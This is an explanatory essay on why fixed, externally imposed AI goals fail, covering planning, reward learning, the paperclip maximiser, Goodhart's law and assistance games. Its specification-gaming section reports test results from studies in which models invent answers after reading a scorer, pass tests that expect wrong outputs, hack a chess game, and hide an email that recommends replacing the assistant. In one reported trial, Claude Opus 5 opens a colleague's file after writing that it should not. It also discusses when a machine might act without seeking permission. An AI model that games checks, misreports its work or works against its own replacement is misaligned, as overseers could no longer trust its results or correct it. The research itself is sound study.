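# Why fixed, externally imposed goals fail in complex environments, and the case for learned and intrinsic goals

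## Goals, rewards and plans

In artificial intelligence, a goal is whatever a system's designers or users set it to achieve. In much of the field's work, a person writes down one objective, either a quantity to increase or a state to reach, and the machine works out what to do by reasoning ahead or by trial and error. The goal is external because someone other than the machine chose it. It is usually also fixed, because nothing the machine learns changes it.

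Critics raise three objections to fixed, externally imposed goals in complex environments. First, a written objective leaves out things its author cares about, and a machine that optimizes hard for the objective will sacrifice them. Second, a long plan rests on many assumptions about what each action will do, and one false assumption can make the plan fail. Third, a distant goal marks success only at the end, so it gives a beginner almost no sign of how to get there. The critics prefer machines that learn their own subgoals, are rewarded for curiosity or for control over their surroundings, or invent their own goals.

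### Planning from a goal statement

A classical planner describes the world as a list of facts, each either true or false. The Gradient's *When AI Plans Ahead* (2019), an introduction by Adi Botea and colleagues at IBM Research, illustrates this with a cake problem that needs only four actions. "Have flour" is a fact, and the action "buy flour" makes it true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

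| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Buy flour | none | have flour |
| Buy milk | none | have milk |
| Mix | have flour, have milk | have batter; flour and milk gone |
| Bake | have batter | have cake; batter gone |

The kitchen starts bare, so all four facts are false. The goal statement is "have cake". The planner has to find a sequence of actions that makes the goal true, where each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out.

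Earl Sacerdoti's *Automatic Problem Solving* (1979) explains that early planners usually searched backward from the goal. Suppose, for example, that the goal is a cake and the kitchen is empty. Only baking produces a cake, and baking needs batter, so having batter becomes a subgoal. Only mixing produces batter, and mixing needs flour and milk, which become subgoals too. Both can be bought right away, so the search stops, and the plan is to buy flour, buy milk, mix and bake. The General Problem Solver and STRIPS, two early planning programs, used a version of this method called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal and picks the action that most reduces the difference. If that action cannot run yet, its preconditions become the new goal and the process repeats.

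The number of possible states to search grows from 16 with four true-or-false facts to more than a billion with thirty. Sacerdoti judged the basic search strategies insufficient for problems of any real complexity, and singled out goals with several parts as especially demanding. Suppose the goal is to have a cake and a carton of milk to go with it. A planner that buys the milk first achieves half the goal, but undoes it by using the milk in the batter. The goal statement doesn't specify which half to tackle first.

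The cake here is a final goal, which the system pursues for its own sake, and the batter is a subgoal, which matters only because it leads to the cake. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), applies this distinction to intelligent agents in general, arguing that an agent will routinely revise its subgoals when it gets new information but normally has a reason to protect its final goals. If a neighbour brings over a bowl of batter, the system no longer needs to get flour, but it still aims to make the cake. The complaint about fixed goals can therefore hardly apply to subgoals, since even a 1970s planner created and discarded them as it went. However, such a planner derived its subgoals from preconditions that a person had written, and it could not learn better ones.

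The classical version assumes that the planner knows whether every fact is true and that each action always has the same effect, so the shop never runs out of flour. Later planners relax both assumptions. Botea and colleagues give the example of a traveller who may miss a connecting bus, so the plan has to cover both outcomes. The limits set by the choice of facts are harder to relax. The kitchen above has no fact for "oven is off", so no plan will include switching it off. Botea and colleagues observed in 2019 that the science of solving well-formed problems was well ahead of the science of forming them, which still relied heavily on human experts.

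### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning does without the table of effects and replaces the goal statement with a number. The standard textbook is by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; one step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and sees the new state. Nobody tells it which actions are good. By trying them it learns a policy, a rule that says what to do in each state. The training aims to increase the whole stream of future rewards, called the return:

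Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Here t is the current time step and Gₜ is the return from that step on. Rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step later, Rₜ₊₂ the reward after that, and so on. The designer picks the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Because chance affects what happens, the agent maximises the expected value of Gₜ, its average over the possible futures.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Discounting also makes distant rewards count for less. With γ still at 0.9, a single reward of 1 ten steps from now contributes about 0.39 to the return, and one a hundred steps from now contributes about 0.00003. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the contribution at a hundred steps to 0.37. But no choice of γ helps an agent that has never found the reward, because every return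 it has experienced is zero and it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

This set-up rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one number. Some researchers dispute it. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a set of notes on the textbook's treatment, applies the idea to chess. A win earns +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Capturing a pawn earns nothing, because a program rewarded for captures may win pawns and lose the game. But if the designer rewards only the result, the learner gets no signal until the game ends, and if the designer also rewards steps along the way, the learner may pursue those steps at the expense of the result.

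A person can also give a new goal to a planner more easily than to a learned policy. If the goal changes from "have cake" to "have pancakes" and someone adds an action for frying, the same planner can search again. A learned policy is trained for a particular goal, and Botea and colleagues point out that it will work poorly for a different one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would even need separate training for a small Go board and a full-sized one.

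### Two paperclip stories

The best-known warning about fixed goals is the paperclip maximiser. It exists in two versions with different lessons.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, a machine that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. Its well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The popular version of the story, in which the AI manages a factory, came later, in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). There, an AI that runs a factory's production is given the final goal of maximising paperclips, with the same result. Retellings combine the two versions. For example, *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, attaches the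 factory job to a line from the 2003 paper, which doesn't mention that job.

The machine in this story reasons correctly and bears no malice. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work, expresses its goal as a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). The score is the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Another clip always adds to the score, however many exist, and the machine can use human bodies as material like any other matter.

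Asking for fewer paperclips may not help. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the case of an AI whose only goal is to make ten. After it has apparently made them, it can still raise the probability that there really are ten, and its goal always favours doing so over stopping. Some commenters on the guide reply that people settle for good enough, and that a sensibly designed mind would do the same instead of combining everything into one function. That is a fair point about what engineers should build, but a true maximiser would still behave this way if they built one.

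In the version of the story told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, nobody asks for paperclips. A laboratory trains a research system to do something sensible, perhaps to obey human orders safely, and the training seems to work. No one can read the preferences that have formed inside its neural networks. The system behaves well because it has learned what its trainers reward, but it pursues a different goal, which is a by-product of the training. When it becomes powerful enough to rearrange matter as it likes, the arrangement that best satisfies this accidental goal per gram of matter happens to be a tiny molecular shape rather like a paperclip. The shape is only an illustration, and on Arbital "paperclip" means any configuration of matter that people would find worthless even on the most broad-minded view. The discussion forum LessWrong has since renamed the machine,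 and its wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, explains that many readers had thought the story was about an AI instructed to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky regards the factory version as a distortion of the original, but the surviving record does not show whether he is right. In his earliest known mention, a mailing-list message from March 2003, he refers to an AI devoted to making infinite paperclips without explaining how it acquired that goal. In a paper from that summer, Bostrom already blames the programmers' design.

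*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* uses two characters, John, who gives the orders, and Mary, the machine, to show where the fault can lie. John may write the goal badly and fail to ask for what he meant, which alignment researchers call outer misalignment. Or he may ask for exactly the right thing, but Mary has learned the goal badly and misunderstands it or does not care about it, which they call inner misalignment.

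Faults in writing an objective and faults in learning it need different repairs. Designers can fix a badly written objective by writing a better one or by having the machine infer what people want. Even a flawless objective does not protect against a fault in learning, because the trained system pursues something else, and someone has to discover this before it causes harm. Replacing badly written goals with learned ones therefore reduces the first danger but may increase the second.

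### Who chose it, whether it can change, and what it measures

The phrase "fixed, externally imposed goal" combines properties that can occur separately. Three separate questions are who chose the goal, whether it can change as the system learns or its situation shifts, and what the system computes it from, such as the result of a game or a sensor reading. The answers are quite different for four familiar kinds of machine.

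| System | Who chose the goal? | Can it change? | Computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Its designers, following the rules of chess | No | The result of the game |
| Thermostat | The householder | Only when someone turns the dial | The gap between the room's temperature and the setting |
| Curious robot | Its designers | The rule cannot; what the rule favours can | The robot's own record of what it has learned |
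| Chatbot | Its developer in training, its user in conversation | The developer's objective seldom; the user's request with any message | Text and ratings in training; the user's words afterwards |

An external goal need not be fixed. A thermostat's goal is entirely external, and its owner may change it twice a day. Nobody worries about the thermostat, partly because it has little power and partly because its owner can always change the setting.

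The curious robot gets reward for learning about its surroundings. Once it can predict what a rattle does, it gets no more reward from the rattle and moves on to a drawer. An engineer wrote the rule that rewards learning, and the robot cannot change it, though from the outside the robot looks like a creature with interests of its own. Researchers call such a reward intrinsic because the robot computes it from its own learning, regardless of who chose the rule or whether the rule can change.

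The chatbot is the hardest to place because it involves more than one goal. The developer has a training objective, typically to predict the next word in a large body of text and then to produce answers that human or automated raters score highly. The user has a request. The trained network may also have picked up tendencies that neither the developer nor the user chose, which are the subject of Yudkowsky's story.

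*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020), argues that a fixed goal can give a system too little guidance to learn about the world. In Go, every stone bears on who wins, so a program can learn nearly all it needs from the goal of winning. In the natural world, most things have almost nothing to do with paperclips, so a system that learned only from the pressure to make more of them would never form the concept "dog". The essay argues that GPT-3 did better because it had no task-specific final goal and simply modelled its domain. The author professes low confidence in all this, and the last step is shaky because predicting the next word is also an objective, which developers chose and which stayed the same throughout training. Unlike the number of paperclips, the next word is affected by almost everything people write about, including dogs.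 A fixed goal from outside can evidently lead a machine to learn a great deal if enough of the world affects the score, so the complaint about guidance is strongest against goals whose score hardly ever changes.

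## Why a written objective leaves out what matters

People care about more things than they can write down. The owner of a video service may want revenue, but also want viewers to learn something and not end up hating each other. Revenue is the easiest to count, so it goes into the objective. A machine that raises revenue can then harm the things left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under fairly general conditions, a machine that optimizes an incomplete objective hard enough can leave the person who wrote it worse off than if the machine had never started.

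### The incomplete-objective theorem

Suppose a town has 10 million euros to divide between roads and schools. If a is the number of millions spent on roads and b is the number spent on schools, then a + b = 10. The council's true utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so an extra million is worth less to a service that already has plenty. The machine that runs the budget has an objective that includes only roads, and it moves money from schools to roads a little at a time.

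| Roads (a) | Schools (b) | Score on the written objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

The first 3 million euros that the machine moves help, because the roads were short of money. After the even split, every further euro does harm. When roads have 8 million, utility is back at its starting level, and it falls without limit as the school budget approaches zero. The written score rises the whole time, so it doesn't show when moving money starts to do harm.

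Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a general version of this budget. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U is continuous and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The machine's objective is a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those J. The machine changes the world gradually, pushing the proxy towards the highest value the constraint allows.

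The theorem says that two statements are equivalent:

1. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact.
2. For every utility level u, every such proxy and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a threshold B such that, if the floor of k lies below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower.

"Compact" here means that the set includes its edges and that every attribute in it stays within finite limits. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. The town meets this condition because no amount of road makes up for having no schools. The condition would fail if the council's utility were simply a + b. A million more for roads would then always make up for a million taken from schools, and the machine could move money forever without doing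 harm.

The second statement depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall. If the law guarantees schools at least 3 million, the machine has to stop at 7 and 3, where utility is 3.04, and the council is better off than at the start. If the guarantee is only 1 million, utility ends at 2.20 and the council is worse off. So an incomplete objective is fairly safe when something else keeps the things it omits from getting very bad.

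Choosing a different proxy doesn't solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. As the recommender optimizes this proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

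However, the theorem describes the limit, where the machine has obtained all the available proxy reward. Real training stops short of that. Whether it stops before or after the turning point is a separate question, which researchers have studied as Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam marks, for example, are a decent guide to what students understand until students have strong enough reasons to cheat.

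Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens to learning agents. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids, branching trees and random networks of states. For each one, they drew a true reward function at random and built ten proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell. That share depends on how the researchers drew their proxies, so it can't be used as an estimate for real projects, but it does suggest that a flawed proxy doesn't always backfire.

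The explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy through the solid in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, this movement at first raises both rewards.

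Then the path hits a face and can't continue straight, so it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still increases the proxy reward. Moving in that direction may reduce the true reward. The same thing can happen at each new face, because the path has to turn again. It is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

This picture gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ (theta). Training cannot reduce the true reward as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved is at least sin θ times the steepest possible gain. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop once the proxy climbs at less than half its top rate. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. But because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle might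 start to fall, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a bound on the angle, and it can fail if that bound is wrong.

When over-optimising a proxy measure goes wrong, it may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that whether it is harmful depends on the measure's rare large errors. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and in most cases assume that the error is independent of the goal. They then examine the candidates with the highest measured scores. The "tail" of a distribution describes how often extreme values occur, and a power law has a thick tail.

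| Goal | Error | Among the highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The measure slowly stops being informative |
| Bounded | Exponential | The measure becomes uninformative; the goal stays on a plateau |
| Bounded | Power law | A higher score comes to mean a worse result; the goal falls back to its average without any selection |
| Power law, thicker tail than the error | Power law | The measure becomes an excellent guide |

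The third case looks paradoxical. A candidate with a low true value needs a large error to reach the cut-off. Under a power law, errors that exceed some value x do so by an average amount proportional to x, so a candidate that needs a larger error also tends to overshoot the cut-off by more. The worst of the selected candidates therefore tend to get the best scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user's taste drifts towards whatever they have recently watched. The measure used to score algorithms underestimated this drift because it gave the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Over a wide range of possible algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, which most people would consider good. Yet of 100,000 algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available would have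 scored 56,539. The example is a toy, and its inventors say it isn't compelling evidence about real recommenders. But it does show that a measure can correlate well with the goal overall and still give its highest score to a poor candidate, which an optimiser would then pick.

The result can be even worse if the error depends on the goal. When the error's tail is thickest for the most harmful outcomes, selecting for high values of the measure can make the expected value of the goal fall without limit.

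*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) infers that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI, since nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The premise seems right where developers can see only the proxy score, as in the town. The paper also suggests that the harmful kind of failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. This is less secure, because the harm depends mathematically on the tail of the error distribution, and not knowing the tail's shape is no reason to think it is thick.

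### What counts as a paperclip?

Designers often leave a word in the objective underspecified. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, takes the instruction to maximise paperclips and asks what would count as one. Do staples or C-clamps count? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long and could never hold paper, if it would snap on first use, or if it exists only in a computer simulation?

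His last question, which matters most to the story, is whether clips just like today's still count as paperclips if nobody could ever use them because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason to keep paper and people around, and it becomes much less threatening. So the disaster depends on what counts as a paperclip, which the instruction doesn't specify.

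Showing the machine a sample doesn't fully specify the goal. If the instruction is "make more things like this", someone still has to say how the new things should resemble the sample, which also has irrelevant properties such as its history and the pattern of dust on its surface. Petersen concludes that nobody can program even a slightly abstract goal completely in advance, and that a machine would have to learn what its goal is.

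A current language model would probably answer most of these questions much as an office worker would, so the designer no longer has to spell out every detail. That solves part of the problem, but a model that can describe what people mean doesn't necessarily act on it, and recent measurements suggest a wide gap between the two.

### Specification gaming in current models

Much of the later training of large language models uses reinforcement learning, and the rewards are proxies as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes what each common source of reward leaves out. When people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices and reduces all their reasons to one number, so a confident tone or neat formatting can earn reward. When an AI judge replaces the people, the reward has the same blind spots as the judge. When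 a program checks the final answer, for example by running tests on code, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached that answer.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where it is possible.

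| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing the rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement assistant |
| Sales | Reaching the quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Coding (one easy setting, one hard) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
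| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | Picking the bad action because it earns more reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file for an article it had to summarise was empty. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

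The most informative experiment compares models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It used four pairs of open-weight models, with the second model in each pair trained from the first. Gaming was more frequent in the second model of every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest in the pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning. Averaged by setting, gaming rose by 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others, which is consistent with how heavily this kind of training relies on code and mathematics.

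Gaming may have risen partly because models became more able to do it, rather than more inclined to. The earlier models struggled with complicated tasks such as data entry, and a model that can't make progress on a task can't game it either. Giving a model more time to reason had only a weak effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

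Two simple remedies helped in part. The first gave the model a way out of impossible tasks, such as skipping the item or ending the attempt. This sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models' rates stayed the same or rose slightly. The second told the model not to use the specific trick available. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made much less difference in coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that a real user rarely knows the trick in advance, and so can't forbid it this precisely.

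Outsiders cannot inspect how commercial models were trained, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained their own small models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) in text versions of simple grid worlds. Each world has an observed reward, which training increases, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In the boat race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but the observed reward is for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction.

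Before training, the small models scored near the bottom on both rewards. After training, those of the two larger sizes shuffled back and forth over a single arrow, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. Because racing earned only slightly more observed reward than shuffling, a model that had learned to shuffle had little to gain from changing.

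In another world, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. Training again raised the observed reward more than the hidden one. The researchers tried crediting individual steps more precisely, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding variety in its output. None of these closed the gap, although prompting the model to explore delayed it.

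The study also reports weaker evidence of gaming by larger models that had no training in the grid worlds. The prompts did not mention the goal or the reward, and a model can't easily game a reward it doesn't know about. When the researchers told one of these models to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, so much of its failure had come from not knowing the task. Its reward was still well below the 48 that another model reached without being told.

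Newer models still show the behaviour. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted hidden answer files, bugs and leaked prompts in text games, where software could detect whether a model used them. The twelve models tested used them in 17.2% of trials on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate test on five models, models generally hacked more on harder puzzles. Explicitly forbidding hacking lowered the rate for all five, but not to zero.

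*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most recent figures, from tests of nine agents in ten kinds of work, ranging from mathematical research to board games. In most tasks, the context makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but a planted clue leads to the answer. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The same agent could behave very differently across tasks, as when Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of its knowledge-work trials and 2% of its board games. On matched tasks, older models cheated less even when they had found the opportunity. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating, but not reliably.

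These percentages come from tests in which the testers deliberately planted temptations to cheat, so they don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. The results also vary widely with the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites figures from the evaluation group METR showing cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and over 30% on another. It also cites a chess experiment in which OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), urges caution about generalizing from that experiment.

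The wording of an objective also affects how agents pursue it. In a related chess test, the original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to show their ability against other players. Some of the apparent cheating was probably a reasonable reading of a vague request, which is the same problem as Petersen's.

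Ambiguity can't explain every case, though. In one CheatBench trial, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's skills. After seven failed designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at the file, and opened it in its next action.

Better engineering reduces the problem. In a benchmark that *Every Model Cheats* cites, closing loopholes in the environment cut exploits by 87.7%. As with the town's guaranteed school budget, the designer can protect what the objective leaves out without writing a complete objective, as long as someone has thought of the loophole.

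### Changing the objective along the way

The main proposed remedy is to keep the goal external but let people revise it, as they would a thermostat setting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this remedy in the same model they used for their theorem.

At regular intervals the person checks the state of the world and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. To choose a good proxy, the person needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility would come from spending one more unit of resources on it. In the town, the sensitivity is 1/a for roads and 1/b for schools. At the start these are 0.5 and 0.125, so the council should tell the machine to favour roads. When a and b are both 5, the sensitivities are equal and the council should tell it to stop. In general, a suitable proxy built from the attributes with the highest sensitivities guarantees an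 improvement, as long as the world stays close enough to the state in which the person chose it.

The guarantee holds only if the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it puts into the mentioned ones. A wasteful machine might close every school to gain one metre of road. Against the worst such machine, the council can guarantee no more than zero gain, by switching it off at once. The machine must also work slowly relative to how often the council checks. If the council checks again only after 7 million has moved, roads will be at 9 and schools at 1.

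Another remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the machine may be unable to improve anything. In the town, freezing the school budget at 8 million leaves no money to move. Combining the two remedies works best in theory. The process reaches the best possible state if the proxy always covers the most and the least sensitive attributes and the machine leaves the rest alone, but this requires the assumptions behind both remedies.

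These results depend on demanding assumptions about the people giving feedback. They must see the true state of the world, know how much each attribute matters to them at that moment, and react in time, and the machine must not stop them from changing its objective. The model assumes that people cannot put everything they care about into an objective, yet its solution requires them to rank all of it correctly at every check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality, and disagreements between several people, to future work.

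Still, the harm in the theorem arises because the objective is incomplete and stays fixed while the machine optimizes it. The proof does not depend on who chose the objective. A reward for curiosity would also omit most of what people care about, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to a goal that people keep correcting.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further and removes the written objective altogether. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. The formal version is an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine play together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine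 begins with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Its estimate of the person's preferences can therefore change even if the preferences themselves stay the same.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it has a plan for the town's roads and estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the council and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it first submits the plan for approval, and the council approves only good plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Seeking approval is best because the council knows whether the plan is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same group, analyses this kind of choice.

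The argument weakens when people make mistakes. If the council gives the wrong answer with probability p, asking is worth 6 − 10p. Once p rises above 0.4, going ahead without permission has the higher expected value. The machine also has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain that the plan is good, and if it is fully certain, it can only see a refusal as a mistake. This does no harm if the machine is right, but it can be certain and wrong, for instance if the preferences it considers possible don't include the ones people actually have.

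Unlike a regularly revised objective, an assistance game therefore does not require people to know their own sensitivities or write anything down. However, their behaviour must reveal what they want, and the machine needs a reasonably accurate model of how they choose and how they go wrong. Someone who eats a whole packet of biscuits may have wanted all of them or may have failed to stop at two. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the machine has to rely on its assumptions about people to tell the cases apart, and a designer has to supply those assumptions or a way to learn them.

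Petersen identifies a similar gap in an earlier proposal, in which the machine acts on an average of all possible utility functions, each weighted by how likely it is to be the right one. Somebody still has to specify what makes a utility function the right one, so most of the problem of specifying an objective remains.

Assistance games are also designed for a machine whose goal is to help but which lacks information about how. When Claude Opus 5 opened its colleague's file, it had already written down what it should not do. More information about people's wishes would not have helped, because the problem was what its training had led it to do. Models that learn to seek reward for its own sake would be a more serious case of the same failure.

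## Why long chains of deduction break, and when they hold

A machine with exactly the right objective can still fail, because its plan may not work. The cake planner deduces from its table of actions that buying flour and milk, mixing and baking must produce a cake. In a real kitchen, this deduction can break in three ways. The table may be false or vague, for instance if the bag marked "flour" contains icing sugar. The facts may change while the plan is running, for instance if a flatmate drinks the milk. And if a plan has hundreds of steps, each with a small chance of going wrong, at least one probably will.

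If every premise is true and every step follows the rules of logic, the conclusion is true however long the chain, which is why mathematicians can trust proofs that run to hundreds of pages. The critics argue that few statements about the world are reliable enough to support so many steps.

### Rules with exceptions

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that a statement of the form "for all X, P(X)" is safe only in mathematics, where people define the world they reason about. Elsewhere, he thought, it is shorthand for the much weaker claim that assuming P in the present context will probably help with certain goals, if it is used with suitable methods of reasoning.

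A logical rule also applies only when its conditions are met exactly. A rule about ovens does not cover a camping stove, however similar the two may be for the purpose at hand. Programmers usually respond by adding another rule. Minsky observed that this works quite well at first, but that each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways. Researchers call such a system brittle because it works well under the conditions its builders had in mind but fails abruptly outside them. Minsky's example was robots that could assemble intricate machinery in factories but could not help with ordinary housework, because homes lack a factory's restrictions on what can happen.

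Minsky did not want to give up chains of reasoning. He suggested treating each conclusion as provisional, looking for more evidence after each step, and keeping several ways of representing a problem so that the system can switch when one gets stuck. He was just as hard on the neural networks of the time, which could do only what they had learned and were poor at reasoning about goals. His essay is therefore an argument for mixed systems, and it gives little support to the idea that learning alone would cure brittleness. (The AI researcher Richard Loosemore later used the weakness of rigid logic to question whether a capable machine would follow its goal statement to an absurd end.)

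In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock judged that plans fail much more often because the planner's beliefs are incomplete than because they are false. He can usually feed his cat by opening a can, emptying it into a bowl and putting the bowl in front of the cat. This will not work if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or is frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. A STRIPS-style planner would need the absence of each exception as a precondition before it could guarantee that the cat gets fed. Planning researchers call this the qualification problem.

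Much of the difficulty disappears if the planner looks for a plan that will probably work, as people do, rather than one that is guaranteed to. But somebody still has to choose which exceptions the planner should consider, and no single choice suits every situation.

### The frame problem

A planner also has to know what an action leaves unchanged. The cake kitchen has four actions and four facts, which makes sixteen action-fact pairs. In seven of them the action changes the fact, as when mixing uses up the milk. In the other nine the fact stays the same, as when buying milk does not affect the flour. A person finds this obvious, but a program that works purely by deduction cannot conclude that the flour is still there unless something in its premises implies it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts there are 100,000 pairs, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the fact unchanged. The computer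 scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. Philosophers have since used the term for the broader question of how a reasoner can tell which of its beliefs an event affects.

STRIPS avoids the long list by assuming that an action changes only the facts in its list of effects. As Pollock points out, this only moves the work to whoever writes the list of effects, who cannot include everything. Striking a match displaces some air, slightly warms the atmosphere and leaves the match unusable. Most such effects never matter, but any of them might. Feeding the cat makes it a little heavier, which matters only if the cat is balancing on a board that will collapse under the extra weight. To know which effects to include, the person would already have to know how to solve the planning problem, which would make the planner unnecessary.

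Pollock notes that planning researchers have traditionally kept their problems manageable by assuming that the planner starts with all the relevant knowledge and that only its own actions cause anything important to happen. The flatmate who drinks the milk violates both assumptions, because the planner did not know about the flatmate and did not cause the milk to be drunk.

The second assumption becomes less safe the longer a plan takes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that some fact the plan depends on will change. A plan that takes a day then has a 79% chance of finishing before anything changes, and a plan that takes a week has an 18% chance. If the planner checks for changes every hour and can replan, most of them will delay the plan rather than ruin it.

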